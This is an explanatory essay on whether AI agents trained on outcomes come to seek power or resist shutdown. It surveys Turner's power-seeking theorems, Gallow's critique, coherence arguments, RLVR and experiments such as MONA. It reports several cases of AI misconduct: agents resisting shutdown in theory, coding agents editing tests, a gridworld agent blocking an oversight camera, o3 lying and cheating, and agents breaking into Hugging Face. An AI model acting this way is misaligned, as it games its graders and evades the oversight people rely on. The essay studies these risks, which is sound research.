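Designers can also combine a reward to maximise with minimums or limits, which gives a constrained MDP. Bowling and colleagues point out that such goals can violate independence. Suppose a taxi firm wants as many passengers as possible but won't accept more than one expected fine. Plan A brings 2 passengers and 1 fine, and plan B brings 5 passengers and 2 fines, so the firm prefers A. If a coin toss decides whether the taxi goes out at all, A brings an average of 1 passenger and half a fine, and B brings 2.5 passengers and 1 fine. The firm now prefers B because both plans are within the limit and B brings more passengers.

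*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that living things have goals like this. If an animal gathers food while keeping its risk of death below a limit, no single reward maximised in expectation could represent its goal.

Preferences that violate only continuity are easier to represent. In 1954, Melvin Hausner showed that agents who satisfy the other three axioms maximise a list of expected utilities in order of priority, so a later number matters only if all the earlier ones are tied. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extends this to rewards that arrive step by step. It also describes a simple case that needs exactly two numbers. One outcome is so bad that any chance of it is worse than every safe alternative, but continuity holds among the safe outcomes. The agent first minimises the probability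 of the disaster and then maximises its expected utility given that the disaster doesn't happen.

Such an agent will never accept a 1% chance of disaster if it can have 0.9%, however much it would gain by taking the higher risk. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that this makes sense only if the two aims can't be traded off, which may be uncommon. But these agents are easier to plan for than constrained ones. If every multiplier is below 1, some deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state. In a constrained MDP, the best policy may have to include randomness and may depend on where the agent starts.

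### What a reward function assumes

Abel and Ho compare a reward function to a sentence and the preferences it expresses to the sentence's meaning. Two reward functions with different numbers can express the same preferences. They also list several ways of stating goals that can express more than Markov rewards, including temporal logic, whose formulas can require events in a certain order. Markov rewards are popular partly because they make it easy to compute good policies.

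Researchers don't always need a reward for each step. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives each whole trajectory a return without assuming that the return splits into rewards for individual steps. This allows for people whose preferences don't fit any Markov reward function.

If we say that an agent's preferences come from an ordinary discounted reward function, we assume three things. Only the histories a policy produces matter to the agent. Once it knows the current state, its ranking of possible futures doesn't depend on how it got there. Delaying two futures by one move shrinks the difference between them by the same factor, whatever the futures are. The owner who likes sea views meets all three conditions and cares only about the journey, so the conditions don't require an agent to care how things end up. A final-state utility would also require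 any two trips with the same start and end to be equally good, so that owner couldn't have one.

These assumptions restrict the agent's whole ranking much more than its best behaviour. An ordinary Markov reward for driving on the left makes LL the best trip, so we could use it to explain why a car drove on the left through both towns. We couldn't tell from that trip whether the car's owner would have been just as happy with RR.

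## Does the tendency to seek power depend on what the utility function ranges over?

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with many different goals would seek the same means, such as survival and resources, because these are useful for almost any purpose. For example, a person saving for a house and a person saving for a boat both need money, and both need to stay alive.

Steve Omohundro made an early case for this in *The Basic AI Drives*. A chess-playing machine can't win games after someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. Omohundro, and later the philosopher Nick Bostrom, expected AI systems with very different goals to protect themselves, keep their goals from changing, improve their own abilities and acquire resources. But Omohundro assumes that the system has goals. His argument doesn't show whether a system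 would seek these things merely because it maximises some utility function, and Shah's twitching robot gives us a reason to doubt it. Alex Turner's work reframes the question as how many of an agent's possible utility functions favour staying on.

### Counting final states

Suppose an agent can switch itself off or stay on. Switching off leads to one final state, Off. Staying on lets the agent bring about any one of three other final states, A, B or C. The agent cares only about the final state and ranks the four without ties. There are 24 such rankings, and Off comes first in six of them. The agent stays on under the other 18, or three quarters of the rankings.

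There are infinitely many utility functions, so "most" needs a definition. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from a single function and rearrange its values. If the function assigns 10 to Off, 5 to A, 1 to B and 0 to C, then swapping the values of Off and A gives a new function with 10 for A and 5 for Off. They call the set of all functions made this way an orbit. A claim holds for most functions, in their sense, if in every orbit it holds for at least as many functions as the opposite claim does.

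We can prove the claim about staying on without listing all 24 members of the orbit. Take any function that ranks Off first, and swap Off with A, with B, or with C. This gives three functions that favour staying on, and no two starting functions produce the same one. So at least three members of the orbit favour staying on for each one that favours switching off. If staying on gave access to n states instead of three, the share of the orbit that favours staying on would be n/(n + 1).

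Ties weaken the result without reversing it. If two states are worth 1 and the other two are worth 0, the orbit has six members. Under three of them the agent does better by staying on, and under the other three it can do equally well either way. If all four states are worth the same, the orbit has one member and the agent has no reason to prefer one action over another.

The count describes the orbit as a whole, not the function we started from. An agent that values only Off will switch itself off, even though three of the four functions in the orbit would keep it on.

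Turner and colleagues work with MDPs in which each state has a reward. They get their broadest results for agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future, because these agents care only about where they settle. In Pac-Man, running into a ghost leads to a permanent "game over" screen, while dodging it leaves thousands of other possibilities open. Avoiding immediate death is therefore optimal for most reward functions over screens, including many unrelated to the game's score. This result depends on the agent looking ahead. With a discount factor of 0, an agent compares only the two possible next screens, and if their rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be better.

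Keeping options open can also be harmless. A robot crossing a room with a vase in it will tend not to smash the vase straight away, because it can't put the vase back together.

### Counting histories

Now suppose the agent also cares about what happens along the way. It has two buttons, left and right, and presses one at each of three steps. Pressing left at the first step switches the agent off, and the screen stays black from then on. Pressing right keeps the agent on, and each of its two later presses turns the screen red or blue.

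An action-observation history records every press and every screen. In Turner's count for such histories, the agent can keep choosing actions after it loses control of what it sees, so we assume here that it can still press the dead buttons. Three presses of two buttons give 2³ = 8 possible histories, four starting with each button. These can be ranked without ties in 8! = 40,320 ways, and the top-ranked history starts with left in exactly half of them. So the count gives no reason to expect the agent to stay on.

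If the agent cares only about what it observes, the count changes. The four histories that follow switching off all look the same to it because the screen stays black, but the four that follow staying on all look different.

| What the agent ranks | Possibilities after switching off | Possibilities after staying on | Share of relabellings that favour staying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last screen | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
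| All the screens | 1 | 4 | 4/5 |
| All the presses and screens | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |

With eleven steps instead of three, staying on would allow 1,024 sequences of screens, and the share in the second row would rise to 1,024 out of 1,025. The shares in the other two rows wouldn't change.

A commenter on Byrnes's essay *Consequentialism & corrigibility* objected that, according to Turner, preferences over trajectories lead to even more power-seeking than preferences over states. This is true for trajectories of observations, because the number of possible sequences grows with every step, but not for trajectories that include the agent's actions. The same commenter later explained that power-seeking arguments fail when an agent values things that power doesn't help it control. In this model, an agent that is switched off can no longer affect what it observes, but it still chooses its actions, even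 though they have no effect.

The share of one half therefore depends on the odd assumption that a program goes on choosing actions after someone has shut it down. If its history ended at that point, there would be one history after switching off and four after staying on, and the share would go back up to four fifths. Shah's result doesn't depend on this assumption, since his repaired function can make any policy optimal even when episodes vary in length. The assumption does affect how common such functions are in the count.

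### Coherence as evidence

In 2021, Turner connected these counts to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Preferences that satisfy the theorem's axioms determine a utility function, except for its unit and zero point. Relabelling the outcomes in the preferences therefore has the same effect as relabelling them in the function, and the share of coherent preferences that favour staying switched on is the same as the share of utility functions that do.

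Turner concluded that coherence over final states can be evidence about what an agent will do, but coherence over action-observation histories is no evidence. Suppose we initially think the first agent is equally likely to switch off or stay on. If we then learn that it maximises a utility function over the four final states, and we consider every relabelling equally likely, the probability that it stays on rises from ½ to ¾. If we instead learned that the agent with the buttons maximises a utility function over its eight histories, the probability would still be ½.

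Turner's result goes further than Shah's argument, which showed only that any behaviour fits some utility function. If almost all utility functions over histories favoured staying on, Shah's example would be a rare exception, and coherence would still be a reason to worry. By Turner's count, that is not the case, so coherence does not give us a reason to worry.

But the evidence from final states applies only if we already know that the agent ranks final states and if we give every relabelling equal weight, and neither condition follows from the axioms.

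Wentworth has suggested another argument for the conclusion, based on how the world works. In a strategy game, players can build and destroy units and buildings, so in the long run the state of the game depends mainly on who has the resources. Anyone who wants to control the distant future of the game has to compete for those resources, whichever future they prefer. This argument doesn't assume that preferences are drawn at random, but it applies only to players who care about the distant future, and not to a player who just enjoys clicking on trees.

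### From the count to real systems

Giving each relabelling equal weight is the hardest part of Turner's argument to apply. A Pac-Man program gets points for eating dots, but most relabellings of that objective would give nearly identical screens very different values for no apparent reason. Turner has pointed out that people who specify objectives don't have that much freedom. His paper with Smith also acknowledges that some members of an orbit are more likely than others, and that designers usually try to choose good objectives, though it adds that harmless objectives may be hard to specify.

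Power and optimal behaviour can also come apart. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V* is the highest value the agent could achieve. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't affect the reward for its current state, and the factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose rewards are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a power of ½, the average reward. If the agent can settle in either of two states, its power approaches ⅔ as γ approaches 1, the average of the higher of two rewards.

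Suppose three towns lie on a one-way road, each with its own reward. A bus takes the agent to the first town, from which it can go on to the second and then the third. An express goes straight to the second. For an agent that looks very far ahead, the first town has a power of ¾ and the second ⅔. But the express is better whenever the second or third town has the highest reward, which happens two thirds of the time. So most reward functions favour the express, even though the bus keeps more options open. The numbers match those in an example that Turner and colleagues use to show that seeking power can be a detour.

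An optimal agent also knows everything about its options. Suppose one room has two unlocked exits, and another has one unlocked exit and two with combination locks. Turner and colleagues' basic definition assigns more power to the second room, since some policy enters the right combinations. But an agent that doesn't know the combinations has more real options in the first room. They suggest a revised definition that uses the best policy the agent can find.

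Optimality turned out to matter less than Turner first thought. For example, an agent might pick at random from the final states that are good enough. Suppose Off, A, B and C have the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, and the agent accepts anything worth at least 3. In half of the relabellings, Off isn't good enough, so the agent always stays on. In the other half, it is equally likely to stay on or switch off, so no relabelling makes switching off the more likely choice. Turner therefore came to emphasise whether changing an agent's target changes what it does, rather than whether the agent is perfectly optimal.

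Turner later argued that a trained network doesn't necessarily pursue reward, and then said he had made a serious error by not listening to a critic of his focus on optimal policies. He still thinks the theorems are informative about an agent that plans with its own utility function, defined over the outcomes it considers, but he no longer thinks we can learn much by applying them to the optimal policies for a training reward. If he is right, we would need to know what an AI's plans are about before we could use the theorems, and we may not be able to learn that from the reward function.

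The theorems in the 2019 paper don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power, and Turner and colleagues said they didn't yet formally understand when an agent that seeks power would take power from others.

### Choosing desires at random

Philosophers have questioned whether the usefulness of power implies that agents would want it. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, describes the usual claim that many kinds of agents would find power helpful for achieving their goals and would therefore pursue it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) quotes Joseph Carlsmith's view that power is useful for achieving objectives almost by definition.

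In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow replies that being a billionaire might help him too, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because it would take too much time and he might fail. If we define power as whatever helps an agent achieve its ends without having to give anything up, then power is useful only in the sense that free birthday candles are. To predict what an agent will do, we have to compare its options, including what it would have to give up for each.

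Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia and assigns each possible world a random value for Sia, independent of the others and with the same average. He lets the worlds include what Sia chooses, because a machine that wants to calculate the digits of π might prefer not to stop calculating to seize power. Sia's desires are therefore a kind of history utility. In a single decision between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one, however we describe them.

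When an agent has three or more acts to choose from, Gallow finds a slight bias towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose two acts each lead to a known world, and a third leads to one of four other worlds with equal probability. The third act's expected utility is an average of four random numbers, so it is less likely than the other two to be extremely high or low. If the utilities follow a normal distribution, the third act is best about 28% of the time, and each of the others about 36%. Gallow sees no reason to think that gaining resources or new technology generally leaves less to chance. For example, a machine that has made itself much more intelligent may find it hard to predict what it will do next.

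Sia also tends to keep its desires. Suppose it will later choose between prizes a and b, but can first change its desires so that it is certain to choose a. It could end up with a and its old desires, b and its old desires, or a and new desires. If each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, keeping its old desires is best two thirds of the time.

The third bias is towards acts that allow more choices later, and it works much like Turner's count. Suppose a game offers a different prize on each of five days and ends when Sia takes one. If each prize is equally likely to be Sia's favourite, there is a four in five chance that Sia should wait on the first day. The bias appears even though Gallow's worlds include Sia's choices, because taking a prize ends the game. The agent with the dead buttons showed no such bias only because it had as many choices to make after switching off as after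 staying on.

An agent with random desires can favour a future with more choices over one in which it is sure to survive. Gallow imagines that such an agent, Sia, can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If Sia survives, it gets the same choice again, and so on. Most of the plans available at the start involve playing at least once, so if Sia picks a plan and sticks to it, it will probably play.

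Gallow concludes that these biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence. An act can be more likely than each of its alternatives and still be very unlikely. People who pick a number between one and a billion prefer round numbers, but hardly anyone will pick 500,000,000. This is a fair criticism of arguments that rely on random desires. It is less relevant to someone who expects AI systems to have particular kinds of desires, and Gallow says we need to find out which desires they are likely to have.

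### The agent that wants to keep twitching

An even split among history utilities doesn't mean that a particular agent with a history utility is indifferent to being shut down. Let's return to the agent with two buttons and suppose that, at the last two steps, pressing right makes a mechanical arm twitch if the agent is still on. Here are three simple history utilities, each concerned only with those two steps:

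| What the agent wants | Best result after switching off | Best result after staying on |
|---|---|---|
| To press the right button as often as possible | 2 presses | 2 presses |
| To twitch as often as possible | 0 twitches | 2 twitches |
| To twitch as little as possible | 0 twitches | 0 twitches |

Only the agent that wants to twitch has a reason to stay on, because it can't twitch once it is off, though it doesn't care what state the world ends up in. If we shuffle its utilities among the eight histories, many of the new utility functions favour switching off. But few people would think to ask for the behaviour those functions reward, such as switching off and then pressing buttons that no longer do anything in a certain order.

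Over a longer period, such an agent could have reason to do much more than twitch. It cares about what happens along the way, and much of that is still in the future. Like the machine that stopped earning points to repair itself, it would gain from protecting its power supply, collecting spare parts and stopping people from unplugging it. So Byrnes's distinction doesn't separate agents that seek power from agents that don't.

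This requires the agent to choose actions by considering their effects on future twitching. One of Byrnes's commenters pointed out that someone might write code that moves a robot's arm because they like the result, and the code need not search through possible actions. Since such a robot doesn't make plans, it would never plan to guard its power supply.

Turner has argued that many of the objectives people actually specify are like wanting more twitches, in that more counts as better and the agent has some way to keep earning points. OpenAI's boat, for example, could keep collecting points in its lagoon for as long as it ran. If an AI's history utility resembled such a score, and the AI planned far ahead, the even split among all history utilities would give little reason to expect it not to seek power.

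Other simple history utilities give an agent much less use for power. Gallow's example is a machine that wants only to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources or improve its own intelligence would only make you wait longer. A machine that wants to play one song to the end needs to survive for only a few minutes, and one that wants never to tell a lie can do so while switched off. If the twitching agent cared only about twitching in the next second, it would have no use for spare parts either.

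## Why would a trained AI come to care about future states?

Gallow's criticism doesn't settle which desires AI systems are likely to have. A machine that wants to fetch one quart of milk and a machine that wants paperclips in 3000 AD can both satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Anyone who expects the second kind of machine has to explain what about the way people build, train or use AI would produce it.

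### A push towards coherence

In 2021 Katja Grace of AI Impacts argued that people had read too much into Shah's result. Shah showed how to construct a utility function for any behaviour, so coherence doesn't rule any behaviour out. But it could still make some behaviours much more likely than others, which is enough to matter for prediction.

The argument depends on what happens inside the agent. Grace imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy just sitting there. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are standing still, but we expect the second to drive off once the couple agrees on where to go.

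In Grace's AI example, Assistant-Bot buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and finally accepts a $1 discount for limiting the membership to evenings. The user now pays $6 for a membership with morning classes they can't attend. An observer could explain this by supposing that the bot enjoys talking to the gym's sales bot. But if the bot wants its user to have money and a good membership, and just weighs the two differently in each comparison, it has a reason to change. Its makers have a similar reason to change it, and a more consistent rival might take its customers.

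Grace guesses that such an agent will end up with preferences close to those it started with. If it would trade anything from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one, it will probably settle on a rate of about twelve. It probably won't come to want one exact sequence of red and blue balls, or something unrelated, such as riding a dolphin. Few agents would become like Shah's twitching robot by revising their preferences. An agent with a steady exchange rate wastes less, so it gets more of what it wants, much as a company does better with one chief executive than with three who keep reversing each other's decisions.

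This is a good reply to the claim that Shah's construction makes coherence irrelevant to prediction, but it doesn't show that preferences about conduct will become preferences about future states. Grace notes that an agent that values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days isn't inconsistent, so it has no internal pressure to change. By the same reasoning, a customer who wants to see the waiter run could become more consistent and just get better at making the waiter run. Grace expects AI systems to start out caring about ordinary things such as money, points and clicks, and the prediction depends mostly on that expectation.

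In the discussion that followed, Grace and Shah found that they disagreed less than it had seemed. Grace distinguished having goals weakly from having them strongly, and thought that coherence pushes an agent from the first to the second. Shah agreed that this made sense, though he didn't know how strong the push was. He had been objecting to an earlier step, from being intelligent to having goals at all. His examples were expert systems, which apply rules written by specialists, and the language model GPT-3. It was questionable whether either could be said to care about anything.

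Richard Ngo objected that nobody knows what it means for a real agent to be a coherent maximiser internally. He compared utility to health points in a video game, where a character dies when its points run out. People also die if they suffer enough damage, and one could prove theorems about health points, but a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would make no progress. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that a theorem about how to score patients would greatly help doctors decide whom to treat first. Ngo agreed, but his worry was about people who design AI systems, who need to know about concepts, instincts and desires and how these work together.

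The pressure towards coherence may also be weak. Grace points out that people still make inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. One commenter suggested that an agent that keeps losing money to one particular trick could learn to avoid that trick without changing its other preferences. Another thought that an agent would stop its aims from interfering with each other but wouldn't merge them into one utility function, because that would mean giving up some of what it currently cares about. Grace isn't sure that an incoherent agent should, by its own standards, want to become coherent, since contradictory valuations could justify almost any change. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) claims only that systems that are already slightly goal-directed will face some pressure towards coherence,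 and arguably towards goal-directedness.

### Customers who want results

Shah discussed a different reason in *Will humans build goal-directed agents?* (2019). People have goals, and giving a machine a goal is often easier than telling it what to do at every step. A machine that searches for ways to reach a goal might also find methods that no person would have thought of. Shah expected these advantages to lead people to build goal-directed AI, but he wanted researchers to look for equally useful alternatives, such as systems that do what a supervisor would approve of.

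People who want results from an AI don't necessarily want it to care only about results. Someone who asks an AI to book a cheap flight wants a seat, but would object if the AI lied to the airline or used another passenger's credit card. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to train their systems to avoid such methods, though how strong that reason is depends on whether customers find out what the AI did.

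Competition could also favour agents with long-term aims, even if customers don't ask for them. One of Shah's commenters imagined an AI offering humanity a bargain in which people get whatever they want until 2200 and the AI gets everything after that. People who act as though they barely care about the distant future might accept. This is a reason to expect that whoever plans for the distant future will end up controlling it, as in Wentworth's strategy game, but it doesn't show that the AI systems people build will make such plans.

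Another commenter proposed that if an AI is goal-directed in part, that part will tend to remove the rest. Shah thought this sounded right, but was wary of talking about an AI's "parts" and pointed out that a proof would need assumptions about everything else in the system.

An AI with preferences about its own conduct may also build another AI that lacks them. A person who can't bear to touch insects might want to keep that disgust and still be glad to build a machine that picks insects up. Similarly, an AI that refuses to lie but also wants some result might build a second AI that cares only about the result and is willing to lie. The first AI would still have its preference. An AI that wanted nobody to lie would have no reason to do this, so the problem is with preferences that refer only to the agent's own conduct.

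### Training that grades only the answer

The most direct reason to expect AI systems to care about results is that developers train them on results. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, a language model works through a problem at length and a program then checks the answer. In the simplest case, the reward for a whole attempt τ is

R(τ) = 1 if the final answer passes the check, and 0 otherwise.

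Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a maths problem and two of them pass. A common method subtracts the average reward, 0.25, from each attempt's reward, so passing attempts score 0.75 and failing ones score −0.25. It then adjusts the model to make the words in the passing attempts more likely and the words in the failing ones less likely. Nobody judges the individual steps, so two attempts that reach the same answer get the same reward. The reward therefore works like a utility function over final states.

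In 2026 Yudkowsky returned to Shah's essay and argued that this general kind of training answers it. In almost any environment that grades an AI on later outcomes, strategies that go in circles will get lower grades. Evolution did something similar to animals, which is why they mostly act as if their desires were ranked rather than circular. Training would eliminate a preference for a history full of circular trades, even though an objector can always invent a utility function that gives such a history enormous value.

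Training would lead an AI to care about future states only if going in circles lowers its score. Suppose an agent has ten steps to finish a six-step task and likes to go in circles, each of which takes three steps. With one circle, it finishes in nine steps and gets full marks. With two, it would need twelve steps, so it fails. A score based only on the result therefore discourages only the second circle. The developer could get rid of both by deducting points for every step. More generally, training can remove a preference about conduct if acting on it lowers the score, but many such preferences, like a preference for polite wording, needn't lower it.

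A reply to Yudkowsky divided his argument into two claims. The first is that the agent cares about outcomes, meaning the future results of its actions. The second is that a very competent agent that cares about outcomes will seek things like survival and resources. The commenter took Shah to be saying that the second claim doesn't support the argument without the first. Someone might build an extremely competent agent that wants only to act at random without looking ahead, and it would not be a threat.

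The same commenter thought RLVR was a good reason to believe the first part, and strongly expected that powerful AI systems would, by default, care almost exclusively about outcomes. But this is a prediction about what AI companies will do, and no theorem guarantees it. The commenter considered the lack of a guarantee important because it leaves room for a safer design. In the commenter's reading, Yudkowsky had tended to assume the first part in his earlier writing without arguing for it.

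Some of the dispute was about what "coherence argument" means. One side wanted to reserve the phrase for the claim that agents effective at steering towards outcomes behave like utility maximisers. The other insisted that it had always covered many more arguments, including Yudkowsky's argument from training. The first usage is more helpful here, because either claim could fail without the other. If companies stopped grading only results, the argument from training would lose its force, but the claim about effective agents would be unaffected.

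A separate comment by the same author gives an example in which the first part of the two-part reply is false. A teacher sets up a pretend stock market for a class of badly behaved teenagers. None of them cares about finishing with lots of fake money, but they care a great deal about making the prices briefly match funny numbers such as 69 or 666. The market will be full of obvious chances to make easy money that nobody takes.

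The reply was that these pupils will soon run out of money, so pupils who trade more consistently will come to dominate the market. Even if nobody wants money, some pupils will happen to trade in ways that earn them more of it, and their trades will count for more. This is right if pupils who go broke have to stop trading. Money is also useful for setting prices, so a pupil who wanted to see 666 on the board all lesson would have a reason to save. But the pressure to trade consistently comes from the rules of the market. For an AI, the equivalent of going broke is a low score in training or a lack of customers, so we again have to know what earns a high score and what customers will pay for.

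### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Yudkowsky cited the break-in as support, arguing that agents with arbitrary preferences about each local decision would have been too incoherent to carry it out.

The incident shows that trained agents can carry a difficult task through. The agents involved may have cared about a future state of the world, about their score, or about acting in ways that training had reinforced. Any of these could have led to the break-in, so we can't tell from the incident which one did.

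### How far a learned aim reaches

Training on results can also produce an agent whose aims stay within a very small world. Chess programs such as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned only from the results of games and became far better than any person, but the final states they steer towards are states of the board. One of Shah's commenters pointed out that nobody has seen them try to shut down other programs on the same computer to get more memory, although more memory would help them win.

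Another commenter described a hypothetical way a chess program might learn to do this by accident. If a computer runs out of memory, its operating system may shut down another program to free up space. A chess program that examined a huge number of positions early in a game could trigger this, use the freed memory to search more deeply, and win more often. Training would then reinforce starting with a very wide search. The program would be changing the world outside the game because that change helped it win, but it would not represent the other programs or have any preference about them.

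The difference between the game and the world is less clear for a language model working on a company's computers. The model already has information about servers, supervisors and tests, and some of its tasks involve changing them. This makes it easier for the model to learn an aim that extends beyond the task, but doesn't show that the model will learn one.

### From imitation to steering

Language models first learn by predicting human-written text, and a model that has only learned to predict can behave inconsistently even when it tries to reach a goal. Karwowski and Douglas (2026) study such models in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*. To get such a model to act, we can train it on records of what people did and how things turned out, then ask it to continue a record that ends in success.

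Suppose hikers choose between two paths to a summit, and equally many take each. On the valley path, 60% reach the top, and bad weather stops the rest. The ridge path has a fork, where the 30% who turn left all reach the top and the 70% who turn right all fail. Two thirds of the successful hikers therefore took the valley path, so a model that imitates successful hikers chooses the valley two thirds of the time. But at the fork it always turns left, as every successful ridge hiker did, so it would succeed every time if it took the ridge. It chooses the valley more often because most hikers on the ridge turned right, a mistake it wouldn't make itself.

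Now let the model learn from its own hikes, again by imitating the successful ones. Its chance of choosing the ridge rises as follows.

| | Chance of choosing the ridge | Chance of reaching the top |
|---|---|---|
| Hikers in the records | 50% | 45% |
| Model trained on the records | 33% | 73% |
| After one round on its own hikes | 45% | 78% |
| After two rounds | 58% | 83% |

Karwowski and Douglas prove that retraining a model on its own actions with reinforcement learning reduces this sort of incoherence and improves its return. This makes precise a claim that Yudkowsky's argument depends on, that training on results makes early choices fit with later ones. But the training fits the model to whatever the return rewards. If a hiking task gave points for wild flowers seen along the way instead of for reaching the summit, the same process would make the model better at seeing flowers.

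Byrnes puts more weight on the difference between imitation and reinforcement learning in *Foom & Doom 2: Technical alignment is hard* (2025). He thinks today's language models get most of their abilities from imitating people, so they often behave decently because people do. He expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of AI, closer to the human brain, that chooses actions because it predicts they will lead to something it wants. Such a system wouldn't get honesty or kindness from imitation, and Byrnes expects it to be ruthless unless somebody works out how to give it other motives. He defended the same expectation after another half-year of progress in AI agents, in an interview with Shapira titled *AI Genius Returns To Warn Of "Ruthless Sociopathic AI"*.

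If Byrnes is right, the good behaviour of current models is poor evidence about how later ones will behave. But his forecast depends on a design that doesn't exist yet. Meanwhile, developers have been adding more and more reinforcement learning to language models, and we can already study whether this makes the models ruthless.

The evidence so far is hard to interpret. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 sometimes lied and cheated in use, and *Steve Byrnes's Shortform* offers two possible explanations. Training may have directly rewarded cheating, because the model got some answers right that way. Or OpenAI's checks may have been impossible to cheat, and rewarding only correct answers may have pushed the model towards "ruthless consequentialism", which led it to cheat elsewhere. Byrnes doesn't claim to know which happened. The second explanation would be much stronger evidence that grading a model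 on results makes it care about results in general, but establishing it would require ruling out the first.

### Several motives, one score

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, give a general account of this in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025). Training keeps whatever patterns of thought lead to behaviour that scores well. Several quite different motives could therefore survive, as with Turner's robot when it could never reach the reward button. A model might want reward, or something closely connected to reward. It might want influence after training and seek high scores to get it. Or it might have a mix of narrower motives that together happen to produce high-scoring behaviour.

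Suppose a coding agent gets a reward during training whenever its program passes a set of tests, which it can't alter. Later, someone gives it a job in which it is able to alter the tests.

| What moves the agent | In training | When it can secretly edit the tests |
|---|---|---|
| It wants the tests to pass | Writes code that passes | Edits the tests |
| It wants people to have working software next year | Writes code that passes | Leaves the tests alone |
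| It wants influence later on | Writes code that passes | Does whatever will keep it in use |
| It has learned good coding habits | Writes code that passes | Carries on as before |

Only the agents in the second and third rows care about the world after the task is over. The first agent aims at a future state, but one that arrives within minutes. The fourth may have no ranking of future states beyond what its habits imply. All four get the same reward in training, so we can't predict from the reward alone which one we'd get. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest considering which motives are simple or common, and which ones the model probably picked up from human text before reinforcement learning began.

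When two motives would otherwise score equally well, mistakes in grading favor the one developers don't want, as Cotra argued about human ratings. If some of the tests for a program are wrong, for example, an agent that wants the tests to pass will outscore one that wants working software. For this reason, Mallen and Shlegeris doubt that the motives developers intend will usually score best.

Their model supports part of Yudkowsky's argument, namely that an agent won't last if its odd preferences keep lowering its score. It gives less support to the idea that the surviving agent will have preferences purely about the distant future, since an agent can get the highest possible score without such preferences.

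### Grading each step

If grading a system by distant results makes it steer towards them, grading it differently should change its behaviour. Farquhar, Varma, Lindner and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested this in *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval).

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the whole discounted return that follows it. MONA cuts off everything after the first reward and adds an overseer's judgement of how good the step looks:

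credit for aₜ = rₜ₊₁ + approval of aₜ.

The overseer may think about the future when deciding what to approve. But the agent gains nothing from an action's later effects unless the overseer foresees and likes them.

In an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. If its program passed thorough tests 60% of the time and trivial tests every time, ordinary training would give the test-writing step an average credit of 0.6 for thorough tests and 1 for trivial ones, so the model should learn to write trivial tests. MONA would instead credit that step with an overseer's rating, which would favor thorough tests if the overseer gave them 0.9 and trivial ones 0.2. In the experiment, the model trained the ordinary way learned to write tests that were easy to pass, and its programs became less likely to be correct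 even as its reward went up. With MONA, it didn't learn to write easy tests.

In another experiment, an agent in a small grid was supposed to push one box into a hole monitored by a camera. The agent received more reward for extra boxes, but the camera would end the episode once it detected a box going in. An agent with ordinary training learned to block the camera with one box so that it could push in others. An agent trained with MONA pushed in only one box, although it could also have blocked the camera.

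These experiments suit the question because they keep the tasks the same and change how credit is given. They show that training can make a system less inclined to set up a later payoff, so capable systems don't have to learn to do this. However, the agent may miss good plans that its overseer doesn't understand, which are among the things customers would most like to buy. MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that an agent can complete in a single step. The experiments measured only what the agents did, so they leave open whether an agent that has learned to take approved steps cares about the steps, about approval, or about something else that went along with approval in training.

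### Fitting utilities to a model's answers

Mazeika, Yin, Tamirisa and colleagues (2025) studied preferences more directly in *Utility Engineering*, by asking language models which of two possible outcomes they preferred. They selected pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, each described in a few words, such as receiving a sum of money. They asked about each pair several times and in both orders, then fitted a utility function to the answers.

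A model doesn't always give the same answer, so the fitted utility of an outcome x is a bell curve with an average μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)]),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. If x averages 1, y averages 0 and both variances are ½, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

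Such functions fitted larger models better. Cycles like the one in the pizza loop became rarer as models grew, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of the triples tested were likely to contain one. Larger models also gave lotteries utilities closer to the expected utilities of their prizes. Some of the values were unattractive. For example, GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. *Revealed Rationality* lists other work with similar findings about consistency, including a study in which GPT-3.5's spending decisions were mostly but not perfectly consistent, and one in which later generations of models departed less from rational choice than earlier ones.

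This is evidence that training can make a model's stated preferences more consistent without anyone aiming for consistency, but not that models care about future states rather than histories, because the questionnaire only let them choose between described outcomes. Researchers could use the same method with descriptions that include how an outcome came about, such as "the user gets a window seat" and "the user gets a window seat after the assistant lies to the airline". If a model still preferred the honest booking when the dishonest one was $50 cheaper, its answers wouldn't fit a utility function over seats and money.

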